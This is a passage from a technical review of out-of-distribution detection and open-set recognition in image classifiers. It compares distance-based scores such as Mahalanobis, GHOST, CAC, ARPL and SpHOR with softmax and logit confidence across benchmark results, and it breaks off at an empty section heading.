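Grading also depends on how the known classes are defined. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that then receives a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both animals are unseen if the classes are breeds, but known if the classes are dogs and cats. The training images fit either definition, and no distance measure can determine which is intended. There is less ambiguity when a classifier is trained on 100 bird species, since the examples make it fairly clear that the classes are species.

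*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds that benchmarks use inconsistent criteria for dividing known from unseen classes. It also finds that detection results change significantly across several versions of the same test that divide the classes from different perspectives and at different levels of detail.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does without a taxonomy and sorts outlier collections into near, middle and far groups by four measures of distance in CLIP's features. Three of the measures compare images with images, and the resulting order was largely the same across three versions of CLIP. The fourth compares images with the names of the known classes, which makes it the closest to a measure of meaning, but its results were unstable across versions. Because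 the grading relies on feature similarity, it can show whether images that are close in CLIP's features are hard for other networks, but not whether closeness in meaning is the reason.

### Tests that separate looks from meaning

Some recent benchmarks control taxonomic distance more carefully. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into known and unseen sets by splitting up classes that share a parent in WordNet. Using these close relatives avoids the problem with totals. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies the idea to object detection. It removes unseen objects whose meaning overlaps with a known class and sorts the rest into near, far and farther groups. Neither benchmark holds visual similarity constant, so close relatives may still be hard to detect because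 they look like known classes.

Separating the effects of visual and semantic similarity requires cases where the two conflict, such as a toy elephant, which looks like an elephant but is a different kind of thing. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) provides such cases in RoLA, a collection of about 500 photographs of real animals, vehicles and buildings and about 700 look-alikes, including toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances. The study finds a direction in CLIP's feature space that separates real objects from look-alikes across categories. CLIP's features therefore contain the distinction, but finding the direction took labelled examples of both kinds, so this result does not show whether distance alone would reject the toy elephant.

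The opposite conflict is covariate shift, as with the dog in a raincoat. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a network trained on daylight photographs and then given infrared pictures taken at night. A benchmark whose only outliers are unseen classes would not penalise a detector for rejecting known species in such pictures.

Another approach keeps the meaning the same and varies only the individual object. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests whether a system that uses cosine similarity to stored photographs can recognise particular dwarf statues among many nearly identical ones. The paper made half of the 3,382 test cases unfamiliar by removing every stored photograph of the statue being tested. The table shows the results for three pre-trained networks, with the threshold set to accept 90% of the known statues.

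| Network | AUROC | Unknown statues accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.806 | 67.4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.896 | 38.3% |
| DINOv3 | 0.926 | 21.6% |

All the statues are dwarfs, so the unknown ones are as close in meaning to the known ones as they could be, but DINOv3's AUROC was still well above the 0.701 for birds one step away in iNat2021-OSR. The two tests are not directly comparable, because photographs of one statue vary less than photographs of a bird species and the networks had very different training. Comparing networks on the same statues is more informative, because the statues' appearance and meaning stay fixed. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 cut false acceptances by two thirds. CLIP may capture fewer of the differences between the statues because it learns from captions, which rarely distinguish one dwarf from another.

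## Is distance a better signal than classifier confidence?

Every classifier already provides two confidence scores, the top softmax probability and the maximum logit. A distance-based method also needs stored means, covariances or training vectors, so it is worth using only if it detects unseen classes better. Results are mixed. Mahalanobis distance did much worse than confidence scores in one well-controlled test with held-out classes, but some newer methods that combine distance with logits outperform confidence alone.

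### Accurate classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues tested whether a classifier that is good at telling known classes apart is also good at rejecting unseen ones. They trained a small network on the standard open-set benchmarks in three ways, one using the top softmax probability and two using forms of the distance-based method ARPL. Across methods and data sets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

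Part of that correlation must come from differences between the data sets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to reject, while small photographs of everyday objects are hard in both respects. A second test avoids this problem by comparing different networks on ImageNet alone. The correlation was 0.88 for hard unseen classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

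Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the link. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{probability} = p) = p$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Training on unlimited data would produce a calibrated classifier, so a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, and its low probabilities should be better warnings of error. But calibration only concerns images from known classes, so it places no limit on the probabilities that a classifier gives to an image from an unknown class, such as a raccoon if the training data had none.

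The correlation also suggested that rejection could be improved simply by training the ordinary classifier better. Vaze and colleagues trained it for longer, altered the training images more strongly and used label smoothing, which discourages predicted probabilities of exactly 1. The table shows the AUROC before and after these changes, with the average over six benchmarks in the last column. OpenHybrid fits a density model to the feature vectors.

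| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax, original training | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
| Top softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.950 | 0.793 | 0.934 |
| ARPL, original training | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
| ARPL, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |

Better training nearly closed the gap between softmax and the specialised methods. With the same training improvements, ARPL's average was within 0.001 of the maximum logit score's. Earlier papers had compared new methods with a poorly trained baseline, so some of the gains they credited to distance probably came from better training.

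On the harder Semantic Shift Benchmark, the maximum logit score beat ARPL by 0.037 to 0.048 on birds and aircraft, but ARPL led on ImageNet by 0.006 for easy classes and 0.012 for hard ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the link with accuracy reverses at very high accuracy.

### Mahalanobis distance on held-out classes

"The Familiarity Hypothesis" compares the maximum logit score with Mahalanobis distance. For the three small data sets, it averages the AUROC over five random choices of known classes. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

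| Known and unseen classes | Maximum logit | Top softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 easy | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 hard | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing on the hard ImageNet classes and slightly worse than guessing on ImageNette.

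The proponents argue that a single covariance matrix gives each feature the same weight for every class. That weight depends on how much the feature varies across the training data, not on whether it matters for a particular class. Each class's logit has its own weights, so it can ignore features that are irrelevant to that class.

Suppose a network has one feature for fur and one for wheels, each with a variance of 1, and dogs have a mean of (5, 0). A photograph of a dog beside a car has the features (5, 3), and a photograph of an unseen animal with sparse fur has (2, 0). Both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the dog mean, so no distance threshold can separate them. If the dog logit is the fur feature, the dog scores 5 and the unseen animal scores 2.

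The maximum logit score does not account for the wheels, which is a mistake if the photograph at (5, 3) shows a furry toy on wheels. COSTARR is designed to correct this weakness.

Mahalanobis distance still performed worse than the maximum logit score with richer features. When the proponents added 80 classes to the CIFAR-100 training data, the AUROC of the maximum logit score rose from 0.757 to 0.886, but that of Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.540 to 0.588.

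### Separate weights for each class

If a shared covariance is the problem, a distance with its own weights for each class should do better. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues propose such a method in *GHOST* (2025):

1. For each known class $k$, take the training images that the network classifies correctly, and compute the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of every feature $d$.
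2. For a new image with feature vector $z$, find the class with the highest logit, $\ell_k$.
3. Add up the image's deviations from that class's means, each measured in standard deviations:

$$s = \sum_d \frac{|z_d - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}}$$

4. Divide the logit by this sum, and reject the image if the result, $\gamma = \ell_k / s$, is too low.

Suppose a class has feature means (4, 1) and standard deviations (1, 0.2). A known image at (3.5, 1.1) with a logit of 9 has $s = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ and scores $9/1 = 9$. An unseen object at (3, 2) with a logit of 8 has $s = 1 + 5 = 6$ and scores $8/6 \approx 1.3$. If the second feature had a standard deviation of 2 in this class, the same object would score $8/1.5 \approx 5.3$.

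GHOST stores two numbers per feature for each class and never inverts a matrix, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating a full covariance matrix from a few images. However, it does not account for correlations between features.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on MAE-H, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network. Both are large and were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. OpenImage-O is a set of outliers from a public image database. The table gives the AUROC.

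| Network | Unseen images | Top softmax | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-H | Easy ImageNet classes | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MAE-H | Hard ImageNet classes | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MAE-H | NINCO | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| MAE-H | OpenImage-O | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | Easy ImageNet classes | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
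| ConvNeXtV2-H | Hard ImageNet classes | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | NINCO | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | OpenImage-O | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With both networks, nearest-neighbour distance did best on the easy classes and worst on the hard ones. On MAE-H, it averages 0.84 over the four sets, compared with 0.81 for softmax, but that average hides its failure on the unseen classes closest to the known ones. The maximum logit score, which did best in Vaze and colleagues' tests, did worse than softmax in every row.

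GHOST's advantage shrinks with older or smaller networks. On the easy classes, it only tied with softmax on Swin-T, a small transformer, and DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. On DenseNet-121, the maximum logit score beat GHOST by 0.79 to 0.77. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that DenseNet-121's features fit the method's Gaussian assumption less well. A statistical test rejected normality for about 8% of its feature distributions, versus about 3% for each of the two large networks. But DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks, so either difference could explain GHOST's weaker result there.

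These results don't prove that separate weights cause the improvement, because GHOST, unlike Mahalanobis distance, also uses the logit and adds up absolute deviations instead of squared ones. A comparison between classes is more direct evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 10% of NINCO's images and measured the share of each known class that MAE-H both accepted and labelled correctly. The standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean, which is lower when classes are treated more evenly, was 0.21 for GHOST, 0.45 for softmax and 0.50 for the maximum logit score. A threshold on softmax or logits therefore works much worse for some known classes than for others, and GHOST largely avoids this.

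GHOST's error rate is still high. With a threshold that preserves 95% of MAE-H's ordinary accuracy, it wrongly accepts 53% of images from the hard ImageNet classes, compared with 64% for softmax.

### The choice of measure

Part of the maximum logit score's reputation comes from its AUROC results. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* argues strongly against using the AUROC to compare open-set methods, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use and ignores whether accepted images get the right label. The alternative is to fix the share of unseen images that the system accepts and report the share of known images that it both accepts and labels correctly.

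The study trained ResNet-50 on parts of ImageNet. In one test, the known classes were dog breeds and the unseen classes were from distant categories such as vehicles and food. In another, the known and unseen classes came from the same mixture of categories. The study compared softmax and logits with two distance-based methods, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM). The EVM models distances from each training image to the nearest images of other classes. The table gives the percentage of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 1% or 10% of images from unseen classes.

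| Score | Dogs: AUROC | Dogs: at 1% | Dogs: at 10% | Mixture: AUROC | Mixture: at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax | 0.881 | 31.9% | 55.0% | 0.801 | 54.0% |
| Maximum logit | 0.969 | 50.3% | 65.6% | 0.836 | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 55.4% | 61.6% | 0.810 | 54.6% |
| EVM | 0.916 | 30.7% | 58.9% | 0.815 | 52.4% |

The maximum logit score has the highest AUROC in both tests. But at the stricter threshold, OpenMax labels more known images correctly when dogs are the known classes, and the maximum logit score labels the fewest correctly on the mixture. The differences on the mixture are small, and the study concludes that no method offered a reasonable improvement over softmax when known and unseen classes were similar in meaning.

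The comparison slightly favours the two distance methods, because the study tuned their settings on images from extra classes outside the known list. This tuning may explain EVM's poor results with dogs, since the extra classes there were other four-legged animals, and settings that suited them could be wrong for vehicles and food.

### Other sources of disagreement

Detection results depend heavily on the choice of unseen images, even when the network and score stay the same. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for OOD detection, divides its ImageNet outliers into near and far sets. For the top softmax probability with one ResNet-50, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports near-set AUROCs of 0.732 on the hard ImageNet classes and 0.821 on NINCO, and far-set AUROCs of 0.872 on textures, 0.889 on OpenImage-O and 0.917 on iNaturalist. This 0.185 range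 is wider than most gaps between methods. An average over all five sets gives the far sets 60% of the weight, which favours scores such as nearest-neighbour distance that do well on distant outliers.

This also partly explains why Mahalanobis distance did well in the original tests but failed in later ones. Lee and colleagues took their outliers from other data sets, such as house numbers, while proponents of the familiarity hypothesis used held-out classes from the same data set as the training classes. But the kind of outlier cannot be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis distance also lost clearly on the easy ImageNet classes.

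Some outlier sets contain mistakes as well. Rabinowitz and colleagues examined the photographs from Places and SUN, another collection of scenes, that the networks most often assigned to a known class. Many seemed to show that class. A detector that accepts such a photograph is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

Architecture also affects distance more than confidence. *CORE* (2026) found that methods based on feature vectors had the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers. It attributes this gap to the covariance matrix, which can become unreliable when there are many features, and to hubness in nearest-neighbour distance, where a few training vectors are the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others.

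Suppose vectors have 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two random vectors are then about 45 units apart, but a vector at the centre is only about 32 units from each of them. A training image near the centre would therefore be a hub, the nearest neighbour of almost every other image, and images from unseen classes would look familiar because they are close to it.

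A method that ranks first with one network can do poorly with another. NNGuide, which multiplies the classifier's confidence by an image's cosine similarity to a sample of training images, led OpenOOD's ImageNet leaderboard when Rabinowitz and colleagues ran their tests. On the hard ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 0.67 with ConvNeXtV2-H, 0.52 with MAE-H and 0.32 with DenseNet-121. The last figure means that NNGuide usually scored images from unseen classes as more familiar than images from known ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to adapt NNGuide to newer networks and say the adaptation strongly affects its performance, so these numbers may understate what it can do.

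The length of feature vectors can improve some scores and distort others. Wang and colleagues found that scores sensitive to length, such as the maximum logit, did best across their small benchmarks and still worked well on ImageNet, because known classes tend to have longer vectors. Mahalanobis distance can make short vectors from unknown classes look familiar, which may be why the method scored below 0.5 on ImageNette. The scaling in Mahalanobis++ reduces this error but also discards the length information that helps the maximum logit.

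### Does large-scale pre-training help?

The networks in most of these comparisons learned from the labels of the known classes. Networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 learn from far larger datasets without those labels, and might have features that aren't needed to tell the known classes apart. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared CLIP and DINOv2, without further training, to an ordinary ImageNet classifier and concluded that such networks are promising for detecting new classes.

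A more recent test uses Doppeldwarf-306, which was published in November 2026 with *Which Dwarf Is This?* and contains 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in the Polish city of Wrocław. The paper tested both cosine similarity to the nearest stored photograph and the margin, which is the similarity to the best-matching statue minus the similarity to the second-best statue. The table compares the two, again with thresholds that accept 90% of known statues.

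| Network | Cosine: AUROC | Cosine: unknown accepted | Margin: AUROC | Margin: unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.806 | 67.4% | 0.852 | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.877 | 43.8% | 0.916 | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 0.896 | 38.3% | 0.927 | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 0.926 | 21.6% | 0.959 | 7.7% |

With cosine similarity, even DINOv3 mistakes more than one in five unknown statues for known ones. The networks rank in the same order at rejecting unknown statues as at identifying known ones, where accuracy ranges from 82.9% for CLIP to 94.4% for DINOv3. More accurate networks therefore seem to be better at rejection whether it is based on distance or confidence.

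The margin beat plain distance with all four networks. Although it uses distances, it works much like classifier confidence, since softmax probabilities also depend only on the gaps between scores. An unknown dwarf often resembles several known dwarfs about equally, so its similarity is high but its margin is small. The margin would fail with an unseen object that resembles only one known class, as the fox resembles cats.

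The usual nearest-neighbour score, which uses the fifth-nearest photograph, did much worse. It gave DINOv2 an AUROC of 0.637, because half of the statues have four photographs or fewer and the fifth neighbour usually shows a different statue.

The collection tests recognition of individual objects, not classes, so a good result on statues does not imply that distance can detect a new species. Photographs of the same statue also often come from one person. When the paper removed stored photographs by the same photographer as the test photograph, cosine similarity with DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.798. Identification accuracy also fell, mostly because there were fewer photographs left to compare with.

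The kind of pre-training matters as well as its scale. With a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the system identified only 46.8% of known statues. MAE-H was pre-trained the same way, but its nearest-neighbour distances worked well on OpenImage-O after further training on ImageNet's labels.

### "Unseen" classes in the pre-training data

Pre-training creates a problem for these tests, because the network may have already learned from images of a class that isn't on the classifier's list. Vaze and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet with a vision transformer, for which accuracy and AUROC were related differently than for their other networks. Before training on the 1,000 known classes, it had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the "unseen" ones.

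Overlap between the pretraining labels and the "unknown" test classes raises scores because those classes are not new to the network. If a network is first trained on thousands of labels that include "raccoon", it learns features that separate raccoons from dogs, and these may survive when it is later trained only on dogs, birds and frogs. Raccoon images then land away from dog images because of the earlier training. A high AUROC in this case is weak evidence that the network could detect a class it had never been trained on.

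Overlap between the pre-training data and the unseen classes may also help distance more than confidence. Ren and colleagues ran tests with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unseen ones. Pre-training followed by training on the known classes improved both scores, but Mahalanobis distance went from doing worse than softmax confidence without pre-training to doing better with it. CIFAR-10 consists of common things such as cats and aeroplanes, which almost any large collection of photographs contains. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from overlap and how much from better features in general.

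One precaution is to choose pre-training data without the test classes. For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on Places, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. This is much harder with networks trained on images from across the web. The dwarf photographs, for example, come from Wikimedia Commons, a public archive, so some of the "unknown" statues may have been in the networks' training data.

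*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) treats overlap with the pre-training data as a separate task. It argues that systems built on large pre-trained networks will often receive inputs that are outside the known classes but similar to the pre-training data, and that how well a network separates these inputs from the known classes depends on its pre-training method. If a shop's product classifier receives a photograph of a cat, the network's earlier exposure to cats helps, so a test that excluded such inputs would be too pessimistic. A biologist looking for undescribed species needs that stricter test, because no pre-training collection has labels for those species.

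## Can a network be trained to keep unseen classes at a distance?

Most of the scores described so far use a trained network's features without changing them. Several methods instead change the training so that known classes form tight clusters with room for unseen classes between them. No images of unseen classes are available during training, so these methods can only arrange the known classes in a way that might also keep unseen classes away from them.

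### Why ordinary training can leave clusters loose

Ordinary classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, which depends only on the probabilities. The logits (9, 6, 5) and (4, 1, 0) from the earlier example give the same probabilities, so two training photographs of dogs with these logits would have the same loss, although they lie 8.7 units apart. Cross-entropy therefore does nothing to bring them together. The loss also keeps falling as the correct class's logit moves further above the others. With two classes, widening this gap from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.007 to 0.00005, so training can stretch a cluster outwards instead of tightening it.

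In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) measured how far each test image's logits lay from the nearest class centre, and how much those distances overlapped between known and unseen classes, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). After cross-entropy training, the overlap was 0.41 for handwritten digits, 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for TinyImageNet.

### Fixed anchors

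Their method is CAC, one of those tested on plankton. Its fixed point for each known class, called an anchor, lies in logit space. The anchor for class $i$ lies 10 units along axis $i$, so with two classes the anchors are (10, 0) and (0, 10). If $d_j$ is the Euclidean distance from an image's logits to anchor $j$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda d_y$$

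The first term makes the correct anchor closer than the others, and the second pulls the image towards that anchor. An image of the first class with logits (7, 0) is 3 units from its own anchor and 12.2 from the other. The first term is therefore 0.0001 and has almost no further effect. Miller and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the second term is 0.3 and continues to tighten the cluster.

After training, the system replaces each anchor with the mean of the training images that it classified correctly. It then computes a rejection score for each class:

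$$\gamma_j = d_j \left(1 - \frac{e^{-d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}\right)$$

The system picks the class with the lowest score, or rejects the image if that score is above a threshold. The table shows the lowest score for each of four images, using the original anchors for simplicity.

| Logits | Distance to nearest anchor | Factor in brackets | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
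| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0) | 10.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| (40, 0) | 30.0 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

The score works well for images that fall between the classes or near the origin. But the last image scores almost the same as the first, although it is ten times as far from the anchor. The accepted region is bounded because the factor in brackets cannot fall to zero, but the region can extend a long way along each axis.

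CAC reduced the overlap on all six benchmarks, but only from 0.95 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.98 to 0.91 on TinyImageNet. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.760. The top softmax probability scored well below that with the original training, but reached 0.827 with Vaze and colleagues' better training.

Comparing losses on the same network is more informative. Center loss, which was designed for face recognition, adds to cross-entropy a penalty on each example's distance from its class centre. All four versions below use fixed anchors, and the figures are AUROCs.

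| Known classes from | First term only | Second term only | Center loss | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.717 | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Center loss normally learns its centres during training. On TinyImageNet, learning them lowered AUROC from 0.765 to 0.738, perhaps because the images within a class vary so much that they give a noisy signal about where the class's centre should be.

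The fixed anchors are all equally far apart, so the distances between them don't reflect how similar the classes are in meaning. The cat anchor, for example, is as far from the dog anchor as from the truck anchor. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how meaningful the features are.

### Reciprocal points

A different approach represents what each class is not. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) introduced the idea, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, developed it into ARPL. The network learns a reciprocal point $P_k$ for each class, which for cats stands for "non-cat". The distance between this point and a feature vector $z$ with $m$ entries is

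$$d(z, P_k) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert z - P_k \rVert^2 - z \cdot P_k$$

Softmax turns these distances into probabilities, so the predicted label is the class whose reciprocal point is furthest away. A second part of the loss penalises a training image if the first term of its distance to its own class's reciprocal point exceeds a learned limit $R$, which stops the known classes from drifting outwards indefinitely. The system rejects an image that is close to every reciprocal point.

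Suppose the reciprocal points are (−1, 0) for cats and (1, 0) for trucks. A cat at (4, 0) has a distance of 16.5 from the cat point and 0.5 from the truck point, so the system labels it a cat because the cat point is farther away. An unfamiliar object at (0.5, 0) has distances of 1.6 and −0.4, and the system rejects it because both are below the threshold of 8. The method relies on unseen classes landing near the centre, which they often do because they activate few familiar features. An unseen image at (40, 0) would have a distance of 880 from the cat point, so the system would treat it as more familiar than the cat at (4, 0). Chen and colleagues prove that, when both parts of the loss are at their minimum, the other known classes also lie within $R$ of each reciprocal point, but the proof does not cover images from unseen classes.

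Chen and colleagues compared ARPL with a method that pulls each class towards a learned central point, called a prototype. Their measure combined correct labelling of known classes with rejection of unseen ones. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 0.838, prototypes 0.843 and ARPL 0.866. On TinyImageNet, ordinary training scored 0.608, prototypes 0.593 and ARPL 0.623, although results there varied by 0.03 to 0.05 depending on which classes were known. Chen and colleagues argue that prototypes can end up in the region where unseen classes land, so pulling images towards them does not help.

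Training on artificial images raised ARPL's scores to 0.879 and 0.659. A generator produced these images. A second network could not tell them from real ones, but their features were about equally far from all the reciprocal points.

In another test, Chen and colleagues trained ARPL on handwritten digits, and it rejected photographs of house numbers. They present this as an ability to reject data from a different domain. But both collections show the digits 0 to 9, so in open-set recognition these rejections are errors. The network responded to the appearance of the digits rather than to their class.

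### Features on a sphere

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, train the features first and the classifier afterwards:

1. Blend pairs of training images and their labels, a technique called mixup, and apply label smoothing. Use the blended images alongside the ordinary ones.
2. Pass each feature vector through an extra layer and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u$ on a sphere.
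3. Learn a direction $\mu_c$ for each class, also of length 1, and train the network to point $u$ along the direction of its class. The probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{u \cdot \mu_c / \tau}}{\sum_k e^{u \cdot \mu_k / \tau}}$$

   where a smaller $\tau$ gives tighter clusters. A penalty pushes the class directions towards right angles.
4. Discard the extra layer and the class directions, freeze the rest of the network, and train an ordinary classifier on its unscaled feature vectors.

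The feature vector for a blend of a cat image and a truck image should point between the two class directions. Blends therefore act as substitutes for unseen classes and help keep the space between clusters clear.

The next table gives the AUROC for the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Both kinds of training started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and used mixup and label smoothing.

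| Known classes | Cross-entropy: maximum logit | Cross-entropy: nearest neighbour | SpHOR: maximum logit | SpHOR: nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Cars | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.831 | 0.827 |
| Aircraft | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.811 | 0.814 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was much worse than the maximum logit score on birds and cars after cross-entropy training, but the two scores were almost equal on all three collections after SpHOR training. The training, rather than the distance measure, can therefore cause distance to perform poorly. SpHOR also classified known classes more accurately (90.8% against 88.3% for birds, and 90.6% against 81.3% for aircraft), which may account for part of its advantage.

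Keeping class directions at right angles seems to matter little. The pre-trained network did slightly better on the hard classes in all three collections without the penalty that encourages this. Mixup and label smoothing together mattered more, raising the average AUROC on hard classes from 0.794 to 0.832. Label smoothing alone gave 0.791.

Bahavan and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup have opposite effects. On birds, label smoothing raised the average cosine similarity between an unseen image and its nearest known image from 0.69 to 0.75, which makes the two harder to separate by direction. But it also made their feature vectors differ more in length, and the AUROC of length alone rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Mixup lowered the similarity to 0.63 and the AUROC of length to 0.65.

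### Can clusters be too tight?

Although cross-entropy does not guarantee tight clusters, long training often produces them, at least for the training images. When this neural collapse is complete, the cosine similarity between any two of the $C$ class means, measured from their common centre, is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

This puts any two class means 120 degrees apart with three classes and about 96 degrees apart with ten. Dogs are then as far from cats as from trucks, so the distance between class means contains no information about meaning. Each training image's feature vector also equals its class mean, so it contains no information beyond the label.

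One objection to methods that tighten clusters is that a network can reduce the spread within a class by ignoring whatever varies within it. Dogs have many kinds of tail, so a network trained to represent dogs similarly may learn to ignore tails, even though a ringed tail helps distinguish a raccoon from a dog.

Shrinking a feature is less harmful than losing it. Suppose a tail feature has a standard deviation of 2 among dogs, and a raccoon deviates from their mean by 6. If training shrinks the feature tenfold, the standard deviation becomes 0.2 and the raccoon's deviation 0.6. The raccoon is still three standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance does not change. But if the network stops computing the feature, no distance measure can recover it.

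Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the objection with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with and without center loss. The detector combined features from a middle layer and the last stage of the network, scaled them to length 1, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A second, smaller network combined this distance with cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty. Ray trained that network on known images, house numbers and random noise, then tested it on other images of these kinds and on 50 classes from CIFAR-100. Performance was measured by AUROC.

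| Outliers | With center loss | Without center loss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

Center loss tripled a measure of how compact the classes were and slightly raised accuracy on known classes, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but made detection worse. The evidence is weak because Ray ran the version without center loss only once. Five runs with center loss, each from a different random start, had average detection scores between 0.921 and 0.945, so chance could explain much of the 0.012 difference. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing because the five runs averaged 0.893, with a standard deviation of only 0.004, well below the 0.908 from the single run without center loss. The CIFAR-100 images were also the only outliers of a kind that the small network had not trained on.

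Ray suggests that center loss may reduce the space between classes or make the covariance matrix unreliable, but does not test either explanation. Compactness may have helped Miller and colleagues because they used plain Euclidean distance, for which any spread within a known class makes unseen images harder to detect. Mahalanobis distance already corrects for that spread, so it gains little from tighter clusters and still loses any features the network discards to tighten them. If so, compactness helps when it removes harmless variation that hides unseen classes, but hurts when it also removes features that would reveal them.

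### Learning more features

A tight cluster also helps little if the network has learned no feature that separates an unseen class from it. CAC did relatively poorly when trained on only four known classes. On CIFAR+10, its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.928 for a method that also trained the network to reconstruct images. Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes offer too little data for the network to learn rich features.

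One remedy is to train on more classes than the system needs to recognise. As described earlier, the proponents of the familiarity hypothesis added 80 classes to ten known ones from CIFAR-100, which helped the maximum logit score much more than it helped Mahalanobis distance. They ignored the logits of the 80 extra classes when scoring images, so the improvement came from better features. Some features also became more specialised. With ten classes, every feature responded strongly to at least 20% of known-class images, while with 90 classes a few responded to 2% or fewer. But CIFAR-100's classes come in groups of five related ones, so nearly every unseen class probably had a close relative among the extra 80. Extra classes less closely related to the unseen ones might help less.

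In *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition*, Xu and Kao (2025) used drawings of coloured shapes to control which features a small network needed. One network learned to tell blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. Another also had to recognise red circles, so it needed shape as well. Xu and Kao then tested both networks on five unseen combinations, such as blue rectangles and green ellipses. For every combination, the second network separated the Mahalanobis distances of known and unseen images at least as well as the first.

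A further test showed that the first network had learned a little about shape, though its training did not require it. Xu and Kao froze both networks and trained a new last layer to tell green circles from green rectangles. The new layer was 70.5% accurate with the first network's features and 87.3% accurate with the second's. Pink ellipses still lay close to red circles in the second network, despite its more diverse features. The second network also had 50% more training images than the first, so the need to learn shape may not explain the whole difference between them.

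### Human reaction times

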